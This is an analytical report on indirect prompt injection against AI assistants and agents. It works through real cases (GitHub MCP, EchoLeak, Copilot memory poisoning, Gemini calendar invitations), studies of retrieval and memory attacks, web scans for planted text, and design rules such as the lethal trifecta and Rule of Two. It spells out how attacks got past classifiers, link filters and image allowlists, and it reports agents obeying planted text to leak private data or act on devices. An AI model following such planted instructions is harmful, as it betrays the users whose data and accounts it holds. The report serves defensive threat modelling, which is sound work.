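Anyone can open an issue (a bug report or request) on a public GitHub project. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how much an attacker can gain from this limited write access. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, researchers at the security company, set up a demonstration account with several private repositories and a public one containing a small Pacman game. They connected Anthropic's Claude Desktop app to the account through GitHub's official MCP server.

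They then posted a malicious issue on the Pacman repository that read like a slightly odd request from a fan. The opening, which Willison quotes in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, praised the project and complained that its author was not widely recognized. To remedy this, the issue asked for someone to read the README files of all the author's repositories and add a chapter.

The user asked the agent, which was running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. When the agent reached the planted issue, it read data from the private repositories and wrote it into a pull request on the public Pacman repository. Anyone could then read the names of private projects, the user's salary and the user's plan to move to South America.

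heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that GitHub's server works on the user's account and so has access to private repositories. The attacker had no such access and didn't exploit a bug in the server. Instead, the agent acted as a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. Willison says the leak was possible because the agent combined access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. Invariant Labs argues that GitHub can't solve the problem by patching its server, and proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. The agent could then still have read the planted issue, but not the private repositories.

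The user had chances to stop the attack. The issue was in plain English on a public page, and Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, though it gives no figure. Invariant Labs also reports no success rate, so the demonstration shows only that the attack can work. But the attack doesn't need to work the first time, because the issue stays on the page until someone removes it, and any agent that lists the issues may read it.

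### Search indexes, other tools and other agents

Many assistants look up relevant passages before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software converts each passage to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, stores these lists in an index, and adds the passages closest in meaning to the user's query to the context. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) distinguishes public collections, such as open wikis, from closed ones, where poisoning may require an insider. Anyone who can email an employee can add to a company's mail archive, even if the company considers it closed. Planted text can sit unused in the index until a matching query retrieves it, and deleting the original may not help until the software updates the index.

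Whether an outsider can write to the output of other tools depends on where the data comes from. A calculator returns nothing that an outsider wrote, while a customer database may contain names and notes that customers typed in. Dehghantanha also considers third-party services that return malicious responses, where the attacker could control the entire result.

Some systems divide a task among several agents. A stranger usually can't send these agents messages directly, but if one of them reads a hostile web page, it may pass the attacker's instructions to the rest. Chu warns that one compromised agent can spread malicious instructions through a whole system because the agents trust one another. A system can label content as trusted or untrusted based on its source. According to Chang and colleagues, a message from another agent can get either label, depending on the system's policy. If the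 policy is to label all internal messages as trusted, text from an untrusted web page gets that label as soon as an agent repeats it in a message.

### Memory: one write, many sessions

A planted email affects only the sessions in which the assistant reads it, unless the assistant has memory. Many assistants now store notes about the user, such as preferences and current projects, and add them to later conversations. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tested attacks that persist across sessions. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, May 2026) is a large test of what the paper calls sleeper memory poisoning.

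In their notation, $U$ is everything the user supplies in a session, including any attached document, and $M$ is the assistant's memory. A writing step $W$ decides what to store:

$$M' = M \cup W(U, M)$$

In a later session with new input $U'$, a retrieval step $R$ selects entries from the updated memory, and the model $G$ uses them to produce its response $y$:

$$y = G(U', R(U', M'))$$

The attacker controls only part of the document in $U$. They can't see the memory, the system prompt or the model's weights, and they take no part in the later session. The attack succeeds only if $W$ stores the attacker's false memory, $R$ later selects it, and $G$ acts on it. A false memory might be that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address.

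Pulipaka and colleagues tested storage with 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the assistant's conversational behavior, such as what it believes about the user's preferences, and in the other 200 it concerned actions, such as how to use a tool. They had one language model propose attack texts and another criticize the failures, until they had a template that worked across many documents and memories. To test the later stages, they used 400 of the false memories in new sessions without the original document. Half the new tasks were on a topic related to the false memory.

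The table shows results for assistants where the model itself writes to memory. The last column counts only cases where the later session had retrieved the false memory.

| Model | Stored: conversational behavior | Stored: actions | Acted on in a related agent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
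| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

Every model had a lower storage rate when a separate program decided what to remember. GPT-5.5's rate for memories about actions fell from 91.5% to 46.5%. That rate also fell when GPT-5.5 ran in a setup modeled on the Claude or Gemini assistants, so the surrounding software accounts for part of the differences between models.

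The retrieval step selected the false memory for 90% to 98% of tasks on a related topic, but for only 3% to 18% of unrelated tasks. With all three stages combined, attacks on conversational behavior succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of related sessions, depending on the model, and attacks on actions succeeded in 3.0% to 66.0%. The 3.0% presumably belongs to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely stored memories about actions. In unrelated sessions, the success rate did not exceed 5% for any model. An attacker therefore has to guess what the user will ask about later, though guessing the general subject may be enough.

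The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored 24 of the false memories, and Kimi stored 22. These attacks had already succeeded in the main tests, so the results show that the weakness exists in real products but can't be used to estimate how often a new attack would work.

Warnings in the system prompt helped some models much more than others. The best warning, refined by automated search, reduced storage of false memories about conversational behavior to 6.2% or less on every model. When the researchers adapted the attack to that warning, the rate rose to 64.6% for Kimi but stayed at zero for Claude and Gemini.

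Embrace The Red documents a complete attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for businesses. The user uploaded what looked like a biography of Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. Copilot gave an ordinary summary and asked whether it was helpful. If the user replied "yes" or "no", text hidden in the middle of the document caused Copilot to store a new memory. From then on, whenever the user shared a password or code with Copilot, it displayed a preview that loaded a font from the attacker's server, with the secret in the font's web address.

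The memory affected every later conversation until someone deleted it. A small "Memory updated" notice was the only sign that Copilot had stored something. Microsoft had turned memory on by default for business customers. According to its documentation as of April 2026, memory actions left no entries in the audit log, so an administrator investigating a leak might have had no record of when the false memory arrived. Microsoft reported the memory problem fixed in December 2025 and closed the font route in March 2026. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) records no known exploitation and lists the vulnerability with a score of 5.3 out of 10, although Microsoft rated it critical.

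A similar flaw affected the consumer version of Copilot. According to the United Nations University, a web page could plant memories in Copilot when a user asked for a summary of the page. The memories survived password changes and moves to a new device, steps a user might take after suspecting a break-in. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2026.

Storing text in memory can also remove the evidence that it came from an outsider. Chang and colleagues note that a stored rule may return to the context as trusted guidance even though it came from an untrusted document. A defense that restricts untrusted content would then let the rule through, unless the memory system had kept the original source label. Embrace The Red suggests asking the user before storing anything they didn't clearly ask the assistant to remember.

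Tests of memory attacks differ in what they let the attacker do. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts its memory tests with the false entry already in place, so it measures only what happens afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would look quite vulnerable in such a test if it behaved as it did in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, where it acted on 60% of the retrieved memories in related agent tasks. It would look much safer in a test that started with the planted document, because it stored only 6.5% of the memories about actions.

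If version S of the office assistant had memory, its specification would need to change too, because one of the outsider's 20 emails could distort summaries for months. Testers would have to open a new session after the assistant read the email, ask about a related subject, and check whether the false memory affected the answer.

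## How likely is planted text to be read?

An attacker who can write to a page or an inbox still needs an agent to read the text, and most attackers have little control over whether one does. They plant the text and wait, without knowing whose agent will find it or what the user will have asked for. The issue planted on the Pacman project had no effect until the account's owner told an agent to look through the open issues.

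### Text that arrives and text that waits

Email gives the attacker more control, because the sender picks the recipient. The same goes for support tickets and for calendar invitations, which Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists as possible carriers of planted text. Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an attack on Google's office products may be possible without any direct input from the user.

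TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that in autumn 2026, researchers at Salt Labs sent one email to a Gmail account connected to Manus, a general-purpose agent. Manus decoded a disguised program in the email, ran it on a server, and only then warned the account's owner. The flaw has since been fixed.

An attacker has the most control when a system's job is to inspect whatever people submit. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam page for "military glasses" that contained 24 injection attempts aimed at an AI ad reviewer. A reviewer has to read the ad, so the scammer doesn't need to wait for a visitor. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this fooling a reviewer in actual use. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports scripts on the company's platform that contain text meant to sway its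 detection systems.

A web page can also deliver text to a particular computer. Coding agents treat a file named AGENTS.md as instructions. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the security company Forever Security found a malicious one in a customer's Downloads folder. It contained instructions to install malware and send out session tokens, which can give access to an account. The researchers stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. They couldn't establish how the file got there, but assume the browser saved it from a compromised website, which can happen without a click.

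An agent may never read the text an attacker delivers. If the user asks the office assistant about Thursday's budget meeting, it will search a mailbox of 40,000 emails and open a handful. A stranger's email about something else will stay unread.

### Getting past the search step

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured how hard it is to get planted text through such a search. They studied search indexes that fetch the $K$ documents whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent their meaning) are closest to the query's. Let $q$ be the query, $a$ the attacker's instruction, $x$ a short prefix in front of it, and $E$ the embedding model. The search returns the attacker's text only if

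$$\text{sim}(E(q), E(x \,\|\, a)) > s_K(q)$$

where $\text{sim}$ measures how close two embeddings are and $s_K(q)$ is the score of the $K$-th closest genuine document.

They used 11 public collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 queries per collection, they added one malicious document and checked whether it appeared in the top five results. Without a prefix, the document never did. This is unsurprising, since an instruction to answer "Yes" to everything has little in common with a question about foreign bank accounts, for example. Copying the user's query into the prefix helped, but on one collection it worked only about 20% of the time.

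An automated search for better prefixes was far more effective. The program tries random prefixes, measures how close each one brings the text to the query, then tries more like the best ones. It needs only ordinary paid access to the embedding model, and costs about $0.21 per query with OpenAI's. On seven collections, prefixes of five to ten tokens got the malicious document into the top five results almost every time. On two harder collections, prefixes of about 15 tokens typically got it there more than 80% of the time.

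The amount of genuine material on the subject affected whether the attack succeeded, but the size of the collection made no visible difference. In the largest collection, the fifth-best genuine document scored about 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. An attacker would therefore find it easier to target a subject that a company has written little about.

These near-perfect results assume that the attacker knows roughly what the user will ask and which embedding model the system uses. Paraphrasing the query reduced retrieval by less than 10% on most collections, so the exact wording matters less. But guessing the wrong model can greatly weaken the attack. Prefixes built with one small open model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model. The researchers didn't test systems that add keyword matching or re-rank the results, either of which might stop the attack.

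Chang, Bao and colleagues then tried the whole attack on a real mailbox from the Enron email archive, using ten questions its owner might ask and one malicious email for each. The agents often reworded the question before searching, but the search still returned the email almost every time. In a system of several agents running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, one email led to the theft of login keys in up to 80% of runs, compared with 2% to 4% for a single agent running the same model. The researchers suggest that the agent that ran the code accepted it because it came from another agent, and never saw the email itself.

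In all these tests, the attacker wrote the whole document, so the results only hint at how much of a page an attacker must control. The prefix is only a few words long, and with most embedding models it still worked when the researchers scattered its words through the malicious text, though with OpenAI's model this cut retrieval to 6%. If a system splits pages into short passages before indexing them, a long comment might become its own passage, which would put its author in much the same position as someone who wrote a whole document. If the system indexes the page as one piece, the genuine text around the comment would probably dilute its effect.

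### What scans of the public web have found

Several teams have looked for planted text on the open web. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month. The researchers first searched for typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI". They then used Gemini to classify whether each match was out of place on its page, and people checked the results. Phrase matches alone could not show how common planted text is, because most came from articles explaining prompt injection.

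Most of what remained was pranks, advice to AI summarizers, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. A few pages tried to steal data or delete files, mostly in crude ways. The researchers repeated the scan on different months and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600.

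In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases. They then reviewed the matches, but accepted those in HTTP headers (information a server sends along with a page) without further checks. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample.

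Site operators wrote 80.6% of these injections. Another 17.6% were in material such as job postings, and only 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. Planted text on the public web therefore usually comes from the site's operator, although commenters might be a greater concern in a threat model for an office assistant.

The researchers found another 3,312 injections through two search engines for internet-connected servers. Of the 15,387 total, more than half were meant to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it output junk such as random numbers. About 4,000 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets.

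Security companies look specifically for attacks, and they report a more alarming mix. Data destruction made up 14.2% of the cases in Unit 42's records. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes examples that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites by searching for similar phrases. One gave an agent step-by-step instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 lists the same site, so the two collections overlap and can't simply be added together.

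Sewani takes the same wording on several sites as a sign of organized tools. Khodayari and colleagues also found reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of their cases, but saw no evidence of coordination. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Later reports suggest that criminals are becoming more interested in indirect prompt injection. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

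In a newer count, Andrews (2026, *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*) checked the headers of 217 million responses from the September 2026 crawl. She found 7,959 sites with headers written for AI systems, but only 30 with injection attempts, 22 of which were pranks. This count can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because it excludes page content.

Tools and skills that people install for their agents may be a bigger problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* describes a study in which the company Ox Security examined 542,207 software components. The company found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious and 26% of the flagged skills. These percentages cover only flagged items, so they don't measure how common the problem is overall.

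### What the scans miss

None of the web scans covers private mail, which is the main way planted text reaches the office assistant. Common Crawl also skips login-protected pages and most social media. Google has observed injections on social media but left them for a separate study.

Searching for known phrases misses attacks that use unfamiliar wording, other languages or images. It would also miss most data injections, since a forged sender name or a false price needn't look like a command. A site could also show its planted text only to AI agents. Andrews found 136 sites that labeled her source's crawler as an AI bot, so some servers already try to tell bots from people.

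The counts are therefore lower bounds on how much planted text exists. But they may overstate how often agents encounter it, because Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones. Planted text can also stay online for a long time, which gives agents more chances to read it. Among the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

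An agent can also visit a page without its model receiving the planted text. About 70% of the injections in the combined collection were in places that browsers don't display, such as headers and code comments, and many programs discard these before passing the page to a model. But in Andrews's tests, three Claude models did receive the headers during everyday tasks such as checking whether a site was online. The models ignored instructions in the headers by default, but followed them in 7 of 9 runs when the user had told them to follow the site's directions.

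### From planted text to harm

For planted text to cause harm, an agent must read it, follow it and have the tool it calls for. The expected number of harmful actions is

$$H = N \times f \times t$$

where $N$ is the number of sessions in which the model reads the text, $f$ is the share of those that follow it, and $t$ is the share of the sessions following it that have the necessary tool. Suppose that 10,000 sessions read a page, 1% follow its instructions, and 20% of those have the tool. Then 100 sessions follow the text, and 20 harmful actions are expected.

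These numbers are illustrative, but there is some evidence for the last two. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of the injections they had found, with each page in four formats. The models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models given plain text did so 8% of the time, while models available only through a company's service averaged 0.6% across all formats. The true figures for $f$ may be somewhat higher, because some pages were too long for the models to process and some formats left out the headers. But the test covered only summaries, and an agent might refuse to carry out an action even if the same text could influence its summary.

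In a survey by the company Menlo, cited by TechRadar, 36% of consumers had given agents access to email and 20% to financial accounts. These figures are only a rough guide to $t$ because they are shares of people, not sessions.

| Scenario | Sessions that read the text | Follow it | Have the tool | Expected harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10,000 | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| Small models reading plain text | 10,000 | 8% | 20% | 160 |
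| The attack needs email access | 10,000 | 1% | 36% | 36 |
| The search never returns the page | 0 | 1% | 20% | 0 |
| Emails to users of version A, all read | 2,000 | 1% | 100% | 20 |

The last row shows what an attacker gains by choosing the victims. If every recipient has an assistant that can send mail, 2,000 emails do as much harm as a web page read in 10,000 sessions. A single email has only a 1% chance of getting one particular person's contract, though the attacker can try again.

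The actual number of harmful actions could also be far from the expected number. Many sessions may run the same model on the same text, so nearly all of them could fail or nearly all could succeed. An average of 20 could come from a page that usually causes no harmful actions but occasionally causes hundreds.

Most benchmarks measure only $f$, the middle factor. They put the attacker's text in a file or message that the agent has to read for its task, and they give the agent whatever tool the attack requires. A 30% success rate on such a test means that 30% of agents that read the text and have the tool will do what the attacker wants, not that 30% of planted pages will succeed or that 30% of users will be harmed. Chang, Bao and colleagues criticize tests in which the user asks about the "latest email" and that email happens to be the malicious one.

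An engineer can't always estimate how often an attack will succeed by taking the success rate measured with the text already in the model's context and multiplying it by a retrieval rate, because the words that help a text get retrieved can also change how the model responds to it. In one test, GPT-4o-mini ran the attacker's code 4% of the time when the researchers placed the bare instruction directly in its context, and 26% of the time when they added a prefix and let the agent find the email through search. In another test, where the attacker wanted the agent to send out a phishing link, the same change reduced the success rate from 87% to 64%.

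## What can an attacker gain from a summarizer, and what from an agent?

The estimates of harmful actions counted only sessions in which the agent had the tool the attacker needed. A summarizer has no such tool, but its user reads what it writes and may act on it. An attacker can try to make a summary false or slanted, or use it to present a scam as the assistant's own advice. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of a $500 invoice, and planted text makes the assistant report a total of $50.

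An attacker may also want the assistant to refuse to summarize. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes a live page with a false notice that the copyright owner had forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page. Another page contained instructions for AI systems to credit its content to a particular consultant and encourage the user to hire him.

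Criminals can also benefit from false reports. *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how the research group SentinelLabs found malware linked to North Korea that used prompt injection against AI triage tools, which help analysts decide what to investigate. The attacker may need nothing more from such a tool than a report that a dangerous file is harmless.

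An attacker can do all of this with an agent, and can also make it steal data, look for files the user never asked about, send messages in the user's name, make payments or delete things. Sewani, who collected the live pages for Forcepoint, wrote in a blog post quoted by Infosecurity Magazine that a browser assistant that "can only summarize is low-risk", while one that can send emails, run commands or pay is a high-impact target. This ranking is reasonable, but a summarizer is low-risk only if nobody makes important decisions based on its summaries and its output can only appear on the screen. In several real products, the output could do more than appear on the screen.

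### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and Teams messages. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending one email. The attack, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), didn't use a mail tool or any other tool for sending data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how it got past each of Microsoft's defenses.

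1. The attacker emailed an employee. Microsoft used classifiers to stop prompt injections before they reached the model, but this email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. The classifiers let it through.
2. Copilot fetched material related to the employee's question. To match many possible questions, the attacker divided a long email into sections on common office subjects, such as leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each one.
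3. The instructions led the model to take the most sensitive information in its context and put it in a web address belonging to the attacker.
4. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites from its answers. However, the filter didn't recognize an alternative way of writing a link, and the same trick worked for images. A browser loads images automatically, so the employee didn't need to click on anything.
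5. The browser would load images only from a list of approved sites, which didn't include the attacker's server. But the list did include a Teams service that fetches other web addresses on request. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server, using an address that contained the stolen data.

The email also told its "recipient" never to refer to it, so Copilot didn't list it as a source.

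Ravia calls this a zero-click attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link, though they still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The attacker could get only what was in the context at that point, which included the conversation so far and any documents Copilot had fetched, but not necessarily the rest of the mailbox.

Microsoft completed its fix in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said no customers were affected, and *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, also reports no known exploitation.

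Even after the model's mistake, a complete link filter would have stopped the leak, and so would a list of approved sites that excluded the Teams service. The specification for version S already lists the display code in the trusted base, but it should also list every site from which that code may load an image. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a similar failure at Salesforce, whose list of approved sites still included an expired domain. Researchers registered the domain and used it to collect data about sales leads.

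### Text that triggers a network request

A summarizer that prints its answers in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, can let an attacker send instructions to the terminal, even with no images to load. Terminals treat some sequences of characters as instructions, for example to change the color of the text or move the cursor. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* shows that text planted in a file or web page can make a model include these sequences in its summary.

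One sequence made the macOS Terminal look up a domain name through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. If the model put private data into the name, the lookup would carry it to the attacker's server, where the attacker could read it in the log. The user didn't have to click on anything, and the model didn't have to call a tool. The spreadsheet attack from the section on entry points used this route.

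Other terminals have different weaknesses. VS Code's terminal turned the model's output into clickable links containing private data, but it asked for confirmation before opening them. Some terminals let printed text change the clipboard, and in a few, pasting that text could run a command.

Embrace The Red recommends printing control characters in a visible form so that the terminal doesn't interpret them. MITRE, which maintains a standard catalog of software weaknesses, advises developers to remove or neutralize these characters in model output. Security Arsenal's *macOS Terminal ANSI Escape Code DNS Exfiltration* (2026) reports that Apple has fixed the DNS problem, but a developer can't assume that every user has installed the update.

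Even reading web pages can leak data if the model chooses which pages to open. Willison describes an attack on Claude's web-reading tool, which could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, as well as links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links in order. Each request reveals one letter, or up to $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits, so a ten-letter name takes ten requests. The attack also revealed the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

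Even without a "send" button, a product has an outward channel whenever the model's output can affect a request that the attacker can observe.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

These attacks all need the three conditions that Willison (2025) names in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data. Copilot met all three in EchoLeak, because an approved image address was enough to send data out.

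Willison lists 17 reports of such attacks on products from companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel that could send data out. He distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep looking for one that gets through. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three capabilities together.

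Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should run under supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes of state that send no information out of the system, such as deleting a file.

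Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant that an attacker wants to use to steal private mail. In a [BC] design, the assistant processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. In an [AC] design, it has no access to sensitive data. In an [AB] design, it can read strangers' mail and the user's inbox, but can send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person checks the draft.

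An agent may also switch designs during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then turn off outside communication for the rest of the session, and only then open internal systems. Turning communication back on would be unsafe because text from the web would still be in the agent's context.

### Harms that the two rules allow

Willison's rule addresses data theft, so removing one part of the trifecta doesn't necessarily prevent other harms. Meta's rule covers more of them but is meant to prevent only the most serious consequences, and Meta says that following it doesn't protect against less serious ones, such as misinformation in the agent's response. The accompanying diagram, as described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), overstated the protection by labeling every pair of properties "Safe".

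| Harm | Does the attack need the whole trifecta? | Could it happen in an unsupervised agent that follows the Rule of Two? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract text leaves in an image address | Yes | No |
| An agent deletes the user's files | No, it needs no outward channel | No |
| A browsing agent with no private data posts spam on other people's sites | No, it needs no private data | Yes, in an [AC] design |
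| A summary gives a false budget figure | No, it needs no outward channel | Yes, in an [AB] design |
| An email to a trusted colleague contains a false figure | No, nothing has to reach the attacker | Yes, in an [AB] design with trusted recipients |

Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests, does not rule out false summaries. OpenAI acknowledges in its description of the setting that planted text can still affect the accuracy of a response.

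Letting an agent email only trusted recipients may not stop data theft either. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened one of these messages, the software displaying it could send data to an attacker by loading the images in it.

### How the Gemini study rated the harms

A security team has to decide how much effort to spend on preventing false summaries compared with, say, stolen mail. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) rates 14 attack scenarios against Google's Gemini assistants. Most of them use instructions placed in the title of a calendar invitation, which the assistant reads into its context when the user asks about upcoming events.

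Gemini used a coordinating model and several specialized agents, such as one for the calendar and another for home appliances. The calendar agent couldn't start the home agent directly. But its output went to the coordinating model, and text planted in a calendar invitation told that model to wait until the user said something like "thanks" before acting. When the user thanked Gemini for reading out the calendar, it opened the apartment's windows. With other invitations, Gemini turned on the boiler, started a Zoom call that showed the user on video, or sent meeting titles to an outside server.

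The researchers rated each scenario's financial, operational, safety and privacy impact, and used the highest of the four. They then rated likelihood by averaging six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. Most of the attacks needed only a laptop (3), a skilled but not expert attacker (2), no special timing (3), the user's email address (2), less than a day of preparation (3) and a common request from the user (2). The average is

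$$L = \frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6} = 2.5,$$

which counts as "very likely" on their scale. A matrix combines impact and likelihood into an overall risk.

| Overall risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user; opening windows; stealing emails; spreading a worm through stolen contacts |
| Very high | Stealing meeting titles; phishing |
| High | Abusive speech; turning on the boiler; switching lights; finding the user's location |
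| Medium | Spam; deleting calendar events; downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

Ten of these 14 scenarios (71%) have a risk rating of high or above, although the paper gives the share as 73%. The likelihood score measures how easy an attack is to attempt. It doesn't include how often Gemini follows the planted text, so an attack that rarely works can get the same score as one that always works.

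The low rating for disinformation is doubtful. The researchers describe its effect on the user's mental well-being as minor, which should give a medium risk in their matrix, as it does for spam, but their results table lists the effect as negligible. They also rate the financial impact as negligible, which may be right for a misleading news story but not for a false invoice total.

Suppose a false summary makes a company overpay by $20,000. The researchers' scale rates any loss above $10,000 as critical. Even if we give this attack the lower likelihood score they gave phishing, because the victim has to do more, its overall risk is still very high.

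The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Before they published, Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect injections. The researchers estimated that a set of five defenses, including checks on inputs and outputs and stricter separation between agents, would reduce the likelihood score, an average of six scores, to $7/6 \approx 1.17$. Attacks that score below 1.2 are rated "unlikely", so a threat with critical impact would then have a medium risk. If one of the six scores were a point higher, the average would be 1.33 and the risk would be high again, so the improvement depends heavily on a few judgments.

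### What this means for versions S and A

The display determines whether the outsider can steal the contract from version S of the office assistant. In the table, we assume that S's software fetches material once, before calling the model, and that the model can't choose more pages to open.

| Attacker's goal | S, showing only plain text | S, showing images and links | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false budget figure in a summary | Possible | Possible | Possible |
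| A scam presented as the assistant's advice | Possible, if the user copies an address or calls a number | Possible with one click | Possible, and A could also send the scam to colleagues |
| A refusal to summarize | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Theft of the contract | Only if the user passes the text on | Possible if the contract and the attacker's email are in the same context | Possible; A can search for the contract first |
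| Sending mail as the user or changing files | Not possible | Not possible | Possible |

The outsider attacking the version of S that shows images would need the user to ask a question that brings up both the contract and the malicious email. They could improve their chances by writing the email about the contract's subject. In A, text planted in an email about something else could make the model search for the contract and attach it to a message.

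A has all three of Meta's properties, so it needs supervision under the Rule of Two. Limiting its mail tool to approved recipients wouldn't be enough, because A can also edit files and could copy the contract into a shared file if the outsider has access to one. This limit also wouldn't stop an attack that corrupts the user's own task, such as one that puts a wrong figure in an agenda the user asked A to send.

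Displaying S's summaries as plain text closes the image and link channels but doesn't prevent false summaries. The harm from a false summary depends on how the company uses it. An employee who only wants to know what a long thread is about may lose a few minutes, but one who approves payments based on the summaries could lose the company a large sum. If another program reads S's summaries and automatically pays the totals in them, the combined system can act on the world, so its threat model should treat it as an agent.

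## How much can an attacker learn and retry, and does the model's resistance hold?

The outsider in the specifications for S and A can practice without limit on their own account before sending the user 20 emails. Each email might be the best of a thousand drafts, so testing the assistant with first drafts would show little about how well it resists the real attack.

### What the attacker can see

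*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. An attacker with the weights can calculate how a small change to the planted text would affect the model's output. An attacker who can see the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs can tell when a failed attack came close. An attacker with the least access sees only the text that the model writes. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but customers of a commercial assistant usually see only the text.

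Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the defender assumes that the attacker knows the design of the defense. The defender can still keep a small secret, such as a key, that is easy to replace after a leak. A product's design is much harder to replace, and it is hard to hide because employees leave, researchers publish, and anyone with an account can probe the product until they work out how it behaves.

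Nasr and colleagues tested how much hiding a defense's design helps, using MELON, which runs the agent twice. In the second run, MELON replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarize the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from planted text. An automated attacker that knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time against Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. When given the full design, the attacker quickly found a way to make the planted text have a different effect in the summarizing run, and succeeded 95% of the time. Hiding the design therefore lowered the attack's success rate by 19 percentage points, but that benefit lasts only until the attacker learns the design.

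### Defenses that rely on the model

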